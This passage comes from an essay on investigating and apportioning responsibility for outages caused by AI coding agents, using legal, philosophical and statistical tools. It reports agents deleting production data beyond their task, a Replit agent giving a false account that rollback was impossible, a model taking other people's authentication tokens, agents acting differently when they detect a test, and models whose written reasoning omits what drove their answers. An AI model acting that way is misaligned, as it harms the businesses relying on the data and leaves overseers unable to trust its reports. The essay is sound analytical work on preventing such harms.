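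There is reasonably good evidence that fear suppresses reports, but little evidence that leniency makes a service safer. Google says that in its experience a blameless culture produces more reliable systems, but gives no figures.

### Does blamelessness protect managers?

If an investigation finds that nobody did anything wrong, it also clears the manager who pushed everyone to use the agent and the executive who refused to pay for separate backups. *What is the role of individual accountability in patient safety?* reports a similar complaint from medicine, that a "systems" approach wrongly moves all responsibility from individuals to systems. Managers can also stop the process when it threatens them. *Scoping Review of Restorative Justice in Academics and Medicine* describes a company that introduced just-culture methods and saw good results, but halted them when openness threatened management's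 habit of making decisions in private.

This complaint fairly describes a lot of actual practice, but it isn't a good argument for punishing engineers. In the organisation that Dekker and Laursen studied, punishment protected managers well, because after each confession they didn't have to look any further.

A better remedy is to ask the same questions about managers. The European definition covers "other persons" as well as front-line operators, and the substitution test also works for executives. Investigators can ask whether another competent head of engineering, with the same information and budget, would have given an agent access to production without a separate backup. Managers deserve the same protection as engineers if they pass the test, and the same discipline if they were reckless.

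Someone outside the engineer's chain of command should lead the postmortem, because an engineer whose promotion depends on a manager is unlikely to write that the manager's deadline caused the outage. The report should cover decisions about tokens, backups and usage targets as well as the events of the day. A firm that does not punish the engineer may still owe its customers an apology and a refund.

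### What would the investigation look like?

Suppose a company sells tickets for 40 small theatres. One evening an engineer asks a coding agent to free up space on a test server, and goes to dinner while it runs without approval prompts. The agent finds a folder called "old_seats" that nobody has changed for months, and deletes its contents. The folder is a link to storage that the live service also uses, so the theatres can't sell tickets until the next morning.

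The investigator should first stop the agent and copy the records, before anyone asks it to explain or repair anything. Every further message adds to the session, and some tools shorten long sessions by replacing the earlier parts with a summary. The records are in several places:

- The tool vendor may have the session transcript, the standing instructions and the permission settings.
- The model developer knows the exact model version and may have the raw text that went in and out.
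- The infrastructure provider has a log of the requests it received and the token that came with them.
- The ticket company has the code, the history of the token, its rules on agents and the messages in which staff discussed them.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) propose a similar list in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*. They divide the causes of incidents into features of the AI system (such as its training data), features of the situation (such as a malicious instruction hidden in a web page) and errors (such as misunderstanding a request). They say investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system and details of the tools the agent used to tell these causes apart. They recommend that companies keep this information and hand it over on request, because public reports of incidents usually leave it out.

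Next, the investigator reconstructs what the engineer and the agent could see at the time. Allspaw's essay on the Kitchen Soap blog quotes the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, who says people have accidents because they believe that an accident can't happen, that it has no connection to what they are doing, or that the likely benefit is worth the risk. The engineer probably believed that a test server had no connection to ticket sales. The investigator should check whether the documentation said otherwise.

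For the agent, the equivalent is the text the model received before it produced the command. If this text showed that the folder was a link, the model had the information and failed to use it. If the tool left that detail out to save space, the vendor's design was part of the cause.

The investigator can then apply the substitution test to the engineer by giving ten engineers from other teams the same job on a copy of the server, without mentioning the outage, and seeing what they do. This would be fairer than asking colleagues whether they would have gone to dinner, because colleagues know about the outage. Hindsight bias makes a bad outcome look more predictable than it was, and *Reconciling Safety and Safeguarding in Health and Social Care* warns that the severity of the outcome skews people's judgement.

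Suppose eight of them also leave the agent alone. The engineer then passes the test, and it would be unfair to punish them for doing what most of their colleagues would do. But passing shows only that the behaviour was normal, not that it was safe, and the company should be alarmed that most of its engineers would take the same risk. The test is also less dependable here than in aviation, where decades of shared training give investigators a good idea of what a competent pilot does. Engineers have no settled standard for how long they may leave an agent alone.

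### Running the agent again

The investigator can have the agent repeat the task hundreds of times with no memory of the outage, which is impossible with the engineer. This requires a copy of the server with made-up data, and the same model version, instructions, tools and permissions. A single rerun would prove little, because a model's output varies from one run to the next.

Suppose the investigator runs the original set-up 200 times, and then changes one thing at a time:

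| Set-up | Runs in which the agent deleted the seat plans |
| --- | --- |
| Same as on the evening | 12 of 200 (6%) |
| A rival developer's model | 10 of 200 (5%) |
| An added written instruction not to delete shared files | 4 of 200 (2%) |
| Folder renamed "live_seats" | 1 of 200 (0.5%) |
| Test server can read the shared storage but not change it | 0 of 200 |

Twelve deletions in 200 runs are compatible with a true rate of about 3.5% to 10%. If the company does this clean-up every week, it should expect roughly two to five such deletions a year. Yet at a rate of 6%, an engineer who had done the job ten times would have had about a 54% chance (0.94¹⁰) of never seeing one. At-risk behaviour becomes normal when, as here, an engineer's experience is too short to reveal the danger.

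The rival model did about as badly, so the company wouldn't gain much by switching, although both developers may have a weakness to fix. The written instruction probably helped, but a drop from 12 to 4 could still be luck. The clearer name helped a lot. Only the last change made the deletion impossible, whatever the model did. The company can use the table to decide which repairs are worth making, but not to settle who should have made that last change.

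If the agent never repeats the deletion, the investigator should first suspect that the copy doesn't match the original conditions. The original disk may have been fuller, or the vendor may have changed the agent's standing instructions since the outage. An agent may also behave differently if the copy looks like a test. Even with a perfect copy, 200 runs without a deletion would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.5%. The reruns also need to happen soon, because developers retire old models and the one involved may be unavailable after a year.

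### Why not just ask the agent?

Asking the agent why it deleted something takes much less work, and most people do it first. Jason Lemkin, who founded the software business community SaaStr, did so in July 2025, after a Replit coding agent he was testing wiped a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent did this during a "code and action freeze", when nothing was supposed to change. According to Fortune, it called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part" and said it had run commands without authorisation and panicked when its queries came back empty.

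The agent also told Lemkin that Replit's rollback function, which returns a system to an earlier state, wouldn't work, but Lemkin recovered the data manually. He suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or not known the recovery options. A more trusting customer might have given up on data that could still be saved. Lemkin told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's account.

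The apology was a first story that blamed a careless agent. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, gave a more useful explanation. He wrote that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database, which "should never be possible". Replit began to separate the two databases automatically, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent could only plan. These changes suggest that the freeze was only an instruction to the agent and the software did not enforce it, and an investigator who accepted "panic" as the cause would have missed that.

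A model produces an explanation the same way it produces any other text, by continuing the conversation plausibly. When the conversation contains a destructive command and an angry question, an apology is a very likely continuation. The model can draw on the transcript, which the investigator can also read, but it generally has no separate record of the computation that led to the command.

A model's explanation of what it did can be far from what it actually did. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) traced how one of Anthropic's models added two-digit numbers. One part of the network estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

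In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) added hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time. That model has since been replaced, and newer ones may give more faithful explanations, but an investigator shouldn't assume so without testing the model involved in the outage.

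*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone, 2026) argues more broadly that an agent's behaviour isn't reliable evidence of the inner states it would indicate in a person. The paper has no new data, and two of its authors work for a software vendor, but the argument doesn't depend on whether machines have inner states. If an engineer says "I panicked", the investigator should ask about stress and staffing, but it's unclear what there is to follow up when an agent produces the same words.

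An agent's account can still be a useful lead. If the agent mentions a file or a command, the investigator can look for it in the logs. Railway's documentation similarly supported one part of the PocketOS agent's "confession". Reruns can also test an explanation. If the agent in the theatre case wrote that the folder's name had misled it, the investigator could rerun the task with the folder renamed and count the deletions. The invented figures for that case would support the agent's explanation.

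The greater risk is that an apology ends the inquiry. The employees in Dekker and Laursen's study confessed quickly because confessing stopped the questions. An agent has no career to protect, but its apology can also lead the person reading it to stop asking questions, particularly if that person chose the agent's permissions.

### What if four companies hold the records?

The investigator in the theatre case had access to all the evidence, but getting that access may be the hardest part in practice. Just culture developed inside organisations, where one employer controls both the records and the punishment, and under public investigators with legal powers to collect evidence. After an outage caused by an agent, the deploying firm can promise not to discipline its engineer, but it can't force the tool vendor to hand over its standing instructions or promise any supplier that nobody will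 sue it.

Each company therefore has a reason to say little. If an infrastructure provider admits it knew its API lacked a safeguard, other firms can learn from that, but a customer's lawyer can also use it. After the PocketOS deletion, two companies published detailed accounts, in which they were also defending themselves, and the other two seem to have said nothing.

Privacy protections can hinder an investigation even when nobody is being self-serving. Willison's *10 posts tagged “postmortem”* quotes Anthropic's review of three faults that made its models' answers worse in August and September 2025. Anthropic said its privacy controls had prevented engineers from examining the conversations they needed to reproduce the faults. A deploying firm could agree to share its own session, but the transcript might contain its customers' data.

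Aviation needed legislation to deal with these fears. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014*, authorities and organisations may not use safety reports to attribute blame or liability. Employers may not penalise staff over what a report contains, except in cases of wilful misconduct or severe disregard of an obvious risk. In the United States, the reports go to NASA, which the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes as a third party, so pilots don't have to admit mistakes to the agency that can suspend their licences.

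Even in aviation, the boundary between just culture and the courts is unsettled. The European regulation requires aviation and judicial authorities to agree in advance on how to balance safety against the needs of justice, but the European Commission found that only seven member states had such an agreement. Member states must also appoint a body to protect people who report incidents, but only 4 of 31 participants in an industry workshop knew of one in their country.

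Nobody seems to have built an equivalent for coding agents. Contracts could require suppliers to preserve their logs after an outage and give them to a neutral investigator, who would publish the causes without naming individuals. The companies would probably be franker if the law also kept the findings out of court. But the theatres lost a night's sales, and they may need those findings to show which company should pay. This conflict is smaller when airline passengers are injured, because an international treaty makes airlines pay compensation up to a limit without proof of fault. Without a similar rule for outages, the theatres would want the postmortem as evidence, so the companies would have a reason to be less frank in it.

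## Does the agent's autonomy excuse the people behind it?

An investigation may find that the engineer did what most colleagues would have done, that the firm had taken normal precautions, and that the agent still deleted something nobody had asked it to touch. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when a machine causes harm and no human meets the usual conditions for blame. Any of the companies behind an outage could use such a gap as an excuse.

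### Matthias's argument

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) introduced the term and starts from ordinary machines. If someone uses a candle properly and the house burns down, the user is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is, because nobody expects candles to explode. Users learn what a machine will do from its operating manual, or from common knowledge in the case of a candle. Knowing this gives them control over the machine and makes them responsible for the results.

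Matthias argues that learning machines upset this arrangement. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for a harm only if they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen to act differently.
2. The maker of a learning machine doesn't write its behaviour line by line. The behaviour comes from training and experience, so the maker can't fully predict or check it.
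3. The user can't predict it either, and often can't supervise it, because the machine works too fast or has information the user lacks.
4. For some harms, therefore, neither the maker nor the user had enough control to be responsible.
5. Society won't give up these machines, so it has to face the gap.

One of his examples is a lift that learns traffic patterns in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. Nobody programmed the lift to do that or could have known that it would.

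The PocketOS deletion seems to fit the argument. The operator wanted a routine job done in staging, and Anthropic never wrote an instruction to look for a token and delete a disk. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies the argument to AI agents in general: neither the developer nor the user who prompted the agent can predict what it will do.

But Matthias was writing about machines that keep learning in use, so the owner soon has a different machine from the one the maker sold. Lasser-Chere and colleagues point out that a deployed model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed. An agent can read notes from earlier sessions, and every customer's systems are different, but the developer can still test the same model that customers will use. The developer therefore knows more about its product than Matthias's lift maker did.

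### Is the accident foreseeable if the command isn't?

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) argues that responsibility doesn't require control at the moment of the accident. Its example is a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure and injures a cyclist. The driver had no control of the car during the seizure, but knew that one was possible and chose to drive anyway. Similarly, the owner of a self-driving car can't know when it will hit someone, but does know that such cars can hit people.

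Developers of coding agents have published warnings about likely accidents. In its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex (a developer's report on its tests of a new model), OpenAI warned that a simple request like "clean the folder" can lead to commands that destroy data. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS case, came out in February 2026, about two months before the deletion. It reported an increase in "overly agentic behavior in computer-use settings", though not enough to affect Anthropic's decision to release the model. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes the company on "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" during internal use. According to The American Bazaar, the model used a GitHub token that wasn't its own in one of these cases. Nobody could have predicted the exact request that reached Railway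 on 24 April, but Anthropic had already seen this model take other people's tokens.

Developers can even estimate how often such things happen. Vaughan (2026), in *The Agentic Blast Radius*, reports that OpenAI measured destructive behaviour at 0.019% in simulations of its GPT-5.6 Sol model, up from 0.003% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI wrote that the newer model tended to act as if it could do anything not clearly prohibited. If the 0.019% is a share of tasks, a developer whose customers run a million tasks should expect about 190 destructive ones, while an engineer who runs a thousand has about an 83% chance of seeing none. Statistics of this kind can't guarantee that a machine won't make an error, which is why Matthias dismissed them, but a developer doesn't need a guarantee to decide whether 190 is too many or to warn its customers.

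Blame requires more than foreseeing that an accident could happen, though. Every careful driver knows that driving can kill. The risk must also have been unreasonable, given how hard it would have been to reduce. Whether an accident was foreseeable also depends on how it is described. "Something might go wrong" is too broad, because it makes every accident foreseeable, and "the agent will send this request on Friday" is too specific for anyone to predict. A useful description is specific enough to suggest a precaution. For example, anyone who knows that agents may use whatever tokens they find can keep the production tokens where agents can't reach them.

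Each published incident makes ignorance a weaker excuse. By April 2026 the press had covered both the Replit deletion and the Kiro outage. But what people should know depends on their job. Cursor's engineers ought to read the system card of a model they sell access to, while an engineer at a small customer might reasonably rely on Cursor's description of its safeguards. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* calls the user the most obvious culprit, but its examples of users are a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon and the owner of a self-driving car. Both of them chose the technology, whereas in a company management often makes that choice.

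### Who pressed the start button?

A machine may behave independently, but somebody started it. In *The Start Button Problem*, Calderonio (2025) imagines an automated car factory that starts only when a person presses a button. One day a part is missing, and the robots redesign the car to do without it. Calderonio argues that the robots were carrying out a program that included the ability to adapt, for a purpose a human had set, and didn't decide to redesign the car. The factory has to start when the button is pressed, whereas a person who hears an alarm clock can stay in bed.

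Calderonio argues that if a program sometimes refused, the refusal would express the programmer's will. Others have compared the makers of AI systems to parents, who are no longer responsible for their children once the children leave home. Calderonio answers that an AI system never becomes independent in this way, because it always needs another input from somebody.

The argument works against an engineer who claims to have had no part in what the agent did. But starting a process shows only that a person was one of the causes. Calderonio accepts that it "may be too much" to hold the person at the button entirely responsible for the redesigned car, and claims only to narrow the gap.

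Several parties also play a part in starting a coding agent. Anthropic released the model, Cursor let it run commands, PocketOS adopted the product, and somebody typed the request. If an agent runs on a nightly schedule, the last human choice may be months old. The start-button argument applies to all these parties and gives no reason to single out the person who typed the request.

### Can people accept responsibility in advance?

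*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes the head of a research group who lets an agent handle her email. The agent deals with dozens of messages an hour, so she can't check each one without defeating its purpose. Over time it declines so many meetings that a student no longer gets any supervision. She never saw the individual refusals, but she still owes the student an explanation, even if her instructions to the agent were reasonable, because she wrote them and supervising students is part of her role.

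Baum and colleagues call this strict moral answerability, where "strict" means that it doesn't depend on fault. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can't answer for a harm if they had no opportunity to respond to the reasons against it. Kiener replies that the opportunity can come earlier. The head of the group couldn't have stopped a refusal she didn't know about, but she could have taken precautions against neglecting her students every time she reviewed the instructions.

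Answering for something is different from deserving blame for it. She might show that the refusals were justified, or admit that the instructions were inadequate but explain why she couldn't reasonably have known. She can be blamed only if she can do neither. The software's provider may also have to answer if its product failed to follow sensible instructions. That wouldn't make her any less answerable, so on this view an accident is more likely to leave too many answerable parties than none.

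Their account covers one person supervising one or more agents, and they say it would need further work before it applied to institutions or to several people sharing the oversight. Extending it to a deploying firm seems reasonable, because a firm that sells ticketing software has taken on the job of keeping ticket sales running. But strict answerability addresses only part of Matthias's worry. He wrote that holding people responsible can mean expecting an explanation from them, or resenting or censuring them. Strict answerability ensures that someone has to explain the outage, but there may still be nobody to resent or censure for it.

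### Many hands

People often confuse the responsibility gap with the problem of many hands, in which many people contribute to a harm and none of them may seem to deserve the whole blame. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described this problem in 1980 in writing about public officials, and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in 1996. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) cites Nissenbaum in warning that responsibility for autonomous agents may become so diffuse "as to lose its bite".

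*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* illustrates the difference between shared responsibility and a true responsibility gap with the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that capsized off Belgium in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship's design made things worse. Several people were responsible, and it was hard to work out how much each of them was. Better records can help with that, but in a true responsibility gap even perfect records wouldn't identify anyone, because nobody is responsible.

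*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) argues that when an AI agent causes harm, so many people may have contributed that nobody can be held responsible. Developers, platform operators and the people who maintain an agent's add-on skills all contribute in proportions that nobody planned, so "no party clears the culpability threshold". This may be true of some harms, but it's a poor description of the PocketOS deletion. PocketOS could have prevented the deletion on its own, and Railway probably could have too. A party that leaves out a sufficient safeguard can't excuse itself by pointing out that three others did the same. The problem is more serious inside a company like Anthropic, where many people influence a model's training and perhaps no single decision made the difference. In that case, it makes more sense to hold the company responsible than to look for a guilty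 employee.

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) say in *The Responsibility Vacuum* that responsibility can also disappear when a decision takes effect without anyone having both the authority to approve it and the capacity to understand it. Suppose a reviewer has seven hours a day and needs 15 minutes to understand each change, which is enough time for 28 changes. If agents produce 140 changes a day, the reviewer has three minutes for each. The reviewer's name goes on all 140 approvals, but the reviewer can't have understood most of them.

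Companies often respond by adding automated tests. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that this can make matters worse, because a busy reviewer will check that the tests passed instead of reading the code. Their argument is theoretical, with no measurements of real teams. It also leaves whoever set up the workload open to question, since that person had the authority and the capacity to change it. A manager could easily see that 140 changes were more than 28, even though nobody could understand all 140. Romanchuk and Bondar recommend that companies assign responsibility for whole batches or systems instead of basing it on individual approvals.

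### Can anyone blame the agent?

People in experiments readily blame AI systems. Whether such blame makes sense depends on what blame is for.

One purpose of blame is to change behaviour. Scolding an agent may affect the rest of the conversation, but it doesn't change the model's weights. A developer can do more by retraining the model. OpenAI found that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when a user edited files while the agent was working. It trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. An agent's behaviour can therefore improve after a mistake, but the developer has to do the retraining, and can do it without blaming the agent.

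People also blame to express a grievance. They tell the wrongdoer that the victim mattered, and they usually want the wrongdoer to acknowledge it. An agent can write a moving apology, but there's no good evidence that the victim's anger affects the agent. For this reason, *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* considers it absurd to hold today's systems responsible, though it doesn't rule this out for future systems. If a surgeon could replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that did the same job, it would be hard to insist that chips could never support pain.

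Finally, victims want the harm repaired. An agent can help restore a database if somebody tells it to and gives it access, but it has no money to compensate anyone. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* proposes developing ways to hold an AI system, or an entity associated with it, accountable, partly because an agent's owner might die or hide behind shell companies while the agent keeps running. This reason hardly applies to an agent working inside a company, because there is an identifiable firm behind it.

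Some philosophers still think that AI systems could be responsible agents one day. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List 2025) sets three conditions for free will. The system must act on goals and something like beliefs, it must have alternatives to choose from, and those goals and beliefs must make the difference to what it does. A chess computer doesn't qualify, because we can explain its moves just as well in simpler terms, without treating it as an agent that makes choices. A more complex system could qualify if nobody can explain its behaviour well that way. The PocketOS agent might meet this test, since the natural explanation of its search for a token is that it was trying to fix the login problem and needed access.

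List doesn't conclude that such an agent deserves blame, because moral responsibility also requires a capacity for moral thought. Most animals lack this capacity, even though some probably have free will in List's sense. *Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and argues that current language models already respond to reasons to some degree, and that a weak form of this ability is enough. List also points out that people treat companies as agents. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks only living things can be responsible, but a company has money, a reputation and staff who can feel ashamed, whereas a coding agent has nothing comparable to lose.

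Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, takes the opposite view. A language model computes probabilities for its next words and picks among them partly at random. Keshet argues that this randomness isn't choice and that the model's outputs are "neither owned as commitments nor guided by reasons". Lasser-Chere and colleagues worry more about the effects of describing agents as complying or intending. They say this language allows "institutional responsibility laundering", in which blame moves from the people who configured a system to something that can't bear it, the reverse of Elish's crumple zone. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues on practical grounds that if the purpose of accountability is to maintain or improve society, only humans should be held to account.

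The sentence "Kiro decided to delete the environment" can be a useful explanation, as List would say, but it can also hide that somebody gave Kiro the power to do it. An incident report should state both facts. Even if the agent were itself responsible, its guilt wouldn't clear anyone else, just as a firm that gives its production tokens to a contractor it knows is careless can't excuse itself by saying that the contractor acted freely.

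### What is left of the gap?

Some outages are nobody's fault. Suppose a firm gives an agent read-only access and keeps good backups, but the agent runs an ordinary query that triggers an unknown bug in the database and takes the service down for three hours. Nobody deserves blame, because everybody took reasonable care. The agent's autonomy isn't what excuses them, since an engineer could have run the same query with the same result.

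Autonomy makes more difference when the agent does something that would be plainly wrong for a person. If a human contractor at PocketOS had taken a token meant for another purpose and deleted a disk without checking what was on it, most people would have blamed the contractor severely. With an agent, the humans deserve blame only for their own parts, such as leaving the token within the agent's reach or failing to delay deletions. That blame may add up to less than the contractor would have deserved. This shortfall is the part of Matthias's gap that remains for coding agents. It seems tolerable, since the companies can prevent a repeat and acknowledge the harm to customers without finding someone who deserves that much blame.

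The duty to repair remains even where there is a responsibility gap. Matthias mostly treated moral and legal responsibility together, and suggested that when nobody is at fault, society bears the cost through taxes and insurance. That suits one of his examples, a publicly owned Mars rover that falls into a hole during a sandstorm. It works much less well for an outage, because the companies involved earn money from the agent or the service, and their customers had no say in the agent's use. The firm that sold the service still has to restore it and explain what happened. How much it must pay, and how much it can recover from its suppliers, depends on its contracts and the law, including statutes that rule out "the AI did it" as a defence.

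## How should responsibility be divided among the four parties?

People who write contracts and laws need some idea of how to divide responsibility fairly, and so does anyone deciding which company to criticise. Causation gives them very little help, although it is the obvious place to start.

### Why doesn't causation settle it?

Suppose a firm sells booking software to swimming pools, and a coding agent deletes its production database, causing a $100,000 loss. Each of the four parties could have prevented the deletion. The model developer could have trained the model to ask first, the tool vendor could have blocked the command, the infrastructure provider could have required a confirmation, and the firm could have kept the access token out of the agent's reach. Any one of these safeguards would have saved the database, so the absence of each is a but-for cause of the whole loss.

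In *Responsibility and Blame*, the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern define a party's degree of responsibility as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that party. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any single vote could decide the result, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, every winning vote is already decisive, so N is zero and each of the candidate's six voters has a degree of 1.

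The missing safeguards are like the votes in the 6–5 election. Each party's degree of responsibility is 1, and would still be 1 if there had been forty safeguards instead of four. Because all four parties get the same score, the measure can't show which of them should bear more responsibility.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, does produce shares. To calculate it, we add the four failures one at a time in every possible order, charge each party for the harm that appears when its failure is added, and average the charges across the orders. No harm occurs while any safeguard still works, so the party whose failure comes last is charged for all of it. Each party's failure comes last in six of the 24 possible orders, so each party's share is 6/24 of the $100,000 total, or $25,000.

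An equal split would still give each party a quarter of the responsibility if the provider had shelved a fix after another customer lost a database the same way, while the firm had spent a week testing its setup. The shares can also change when nobody's conduct does. If the provider failed to use two available safeguards and the other three parties failed to use one each, dividing responsibility by missing safeguards instead of by party would raise the provider's share to two fifths.

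Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, show that causation rules out few ways of dividing a loss. They call a division unobjectionable if every group of wrongdoers pays at least the harm it would have caused without the others, and at most the harm its participation added. In the swimming-pool case, the $100,000 loss required every party's failure, so the minimum for each party is zero and the maximum is the full $100,000. Every division of the loss therefore passes, including one in which a single party pays everything.

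A judge can depart from equal shares by giving the parties weights for negligence or misconduct. Ferey and Dehez explain that every unobjectionable division corresponds to some set of weights. The weights can therefore reflect who behaved worse, but someone has to judge that before setting them.

### Can a formula include knowledge and cost?

Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which depends on what a party believed before it acted. For example, a doctor gives a patient a drug that is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies from it. If the doctor had no idea of the danger, the degree of blame is zero based on the doctor's own beliefs. If the medical literature documents the danger well, the degree of blame is high based on the beliefs the doctor should have had. An engineer who thinks a token can only change web addresses is in a similar position.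 The formula works with either set of beliefs, so people still have to debate how much documentation the engineer should have read.

These definitions deliberately leave out what else a party could have done. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, build on a measure that includes it. Roughly, a party's blameworthiness is

δ × (M − c) / M

where δ is how much an alternative action would have lowered the chance of harm, c is the extra cost of that action, and M is a number, larger than any of the costs, that sets how much cost should excuse.

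Suppose the provider could have cut the chance of a lasting loss by 40 percentage points for $20,000, and the tool vendor could have done the same for $80,000. If M is $100,000, the provider scores 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 and the vendor 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, so the provider is four times as blameworthy. If M is $200,000, the scores are 0.36 and 0.24, and the provider is only one and a half times as blameworthy. The formula doesn't give the right value of M, which depends on the situation.

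Responsibility is also hard to divide when several safeguards overlap, because each party can say that its own barely mattered. Suppose each party expects the other three safeguards to fail independently, 10% of the time each. Leaving out its own safeguard then raises the chance of harm by at most 0.1³, or one in a thousand. Friedenberg and Halpern discuss a similar puzzle, in which each of a hundred fishermen expects the others to empty the lake whatever he does. They work out how blameworthy the group is, given how hard it would have been for the members to coordinate, and then divide that blame by the Shapley value.

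Calculating Shapley shares requires a cost for every possible combination of parties, which nobody has for a real outage. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) notes that Shapley shares can also put more blame on whoever contributes more to a task, which may not match people's intuitions. The formulas are useful mainly because they show which facts matter, namely what each party knew, what it could have done, and what that would have cost.

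### What would prevention have cost?

In 1970 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed looking for the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost. If that party bears the loss, it has a reason to prevent the next accident.

In an earlier ruling on a sunken barge, *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, the American judge Learned Hand (1947) compared the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of an accident, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Under his test, someone who leaves out a precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L, and several parties can fail the test at once.

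As an invented example, suppose a hosting company has 20,000 customers, and each year one in 2,000 deletes a production database by mistake through the company's API, losing $30,000 on average. Those ten deletions cost customers $300,000 a year. If a 48-hour undo would cost $50,000 a year and prevent nearly all of that loss, the company is negligent not to offer it.

A customer could keep a nightly copy of its data with another company for $600 a year. The copy is not worth $600 as protection against this one danger, because a 1-in-2,000 chance of losing $30,000 each year works out at $15 a year. But it also protects against failed disks, burglaries and botched updates. If the yearly chance of losing the data from any cause is 1 in 40, the copy saves an average of $750 a year, which is more than it costs, so a customer that doesn't keep one is negligent too.

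So both fail Hand's test. The hosting company can still prevent mistaken deletions much more cheaply, since separate copies for all 20,000 customers would cost $12 million a year. A coding agent that makes more mistakes than a person raises the probability of a loss for everybody, so precautions that weren't worth the money in 2023 may be worth it now.

A party that could have prevented harm cheaply isn't necessarily at fault. The Federalist Society's *Best Cost Avoider* gives the example of a household next to a polluting factory. Moving the household may be the cheapest solution, even though it was bothering nobody. Similarly, the car-rental businesses that relied on PocketOS could have printed Saturday's bookings on Friday night for the price of a few sheets of paper, but few people would blame them for not doing so.

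The test can also weaken incentives to take care when nobody knows who the cheapest avoider is. *Least Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2004) shows that parties who can't see one another's costs can't predict who will have to pay. Each party's care also lowers the other's chance of liability, so both take too little care. Four companies that rarely see one another's code are probably in a worse position than the parties in that model. A tool vendor may not know which hosting companies offer an undo, and a hosting company may not know which requests come from agents.

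### Warnings, promises and profit

A warning should change a party's estimate of how likely harm is. Before its customer antjanlaban lost a database on 13 April 2026, Railway might have thought of immediate deletion through the API as a small inconsistency. After that, it had an example of the damage. PocketOS also had a warning, in Railway's documentation, that wiping a volume deletes its backups. A party deserves more criticism for ignoring an actual loss than for overlooking a line in a manual.

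A party's promises affect its share of responsibility because other people take fewer precautions when they rely on them. If a tool vendor advertises guardrails for production systems, a customer may reasonably spend less on its own protections. The advertisement is then part of the reason those protections are missing. This counts against the vendor only if the customer relied on the promise and the promise covered what went wrong.

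Sometimes one party knows something that the others need to know. Railway knew that a deletion was reversible on its website but permanent through its API, and a customer who had used only the website could easily assume the two worked alike. Railway could easily have told its customers about the difference. PocketOS knew how much depended on that one disk, which neither Cursor nor Railway could have known. Crane wrote that some of the company's customers "literally cannot operate their businesses without us", and knowing this gave PocketOS a stronger reason to keep a second copy.

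Profit is a weaker ground for assigning responsibility. All four companies made or saved money from the arrangement, and a company can profit from agents without being careless. But profit does bear on who should help with repairs when nobody was careless. In *Sharing Residual Liability*, Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi (2016) separate several ideas combined in the phrase "cheapest cost avoider", including who can reduce the risk most cheaply and who can best bear it. They find that dividing a loss between two careful parties can be better than putting it all on one, for example when both are about equally good at avoiding the risk. A hosting company can spread the cost of a rare accident over thousands of customers, while the same loss could close a small firm.

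### Who caused the outage, and who made it long?

An outage often has two parts with different causes. Hand's barge, the *Anna C*, broke loose in New York harbour in 1944 because a deckhand and a harbourmaster, employed by two different companies, had fastened it badly. It drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in it. Two tugs with pumps could have kept it afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak because the barge owner's attendant had been away for 21 hours without a good excuse.

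Hand separated the "collision damages" from the "sinking damages". The other two companies split the collision damages equally, because the attendant couldn't have prevented the collision. The barge's owner and the two companies each bore a third of the sinking damages, because the attendant could have prevented the sinking by calling for help.

The same separation applies to a deleted database. Suppose a software firm carelessly lets an agent delete a database, and the hosting company's undo feature should restore it within an hour. The undo fails because the hosting company never tested it, and the outage lasts 30 hours. Assume for now that each hour does equal harm.

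The firm alone caused the first hour. The other 29 have two but-for causes, since nobody would have needed the undo without the deletion. It would be too lenient to charge the firm for one hour, and too harsh to charge it for all 30. Ferey and Dehez's formula gives the firm the first hour and divides the rest:

| | Software firm | Hosting company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal weights for the last 29 hours | 1 + 14.5 = 15.5 hours | 14.5 hours |
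| Weights of 25% and 75% | 1 + 7.25 = 8.25 hours | 21.75 hours |

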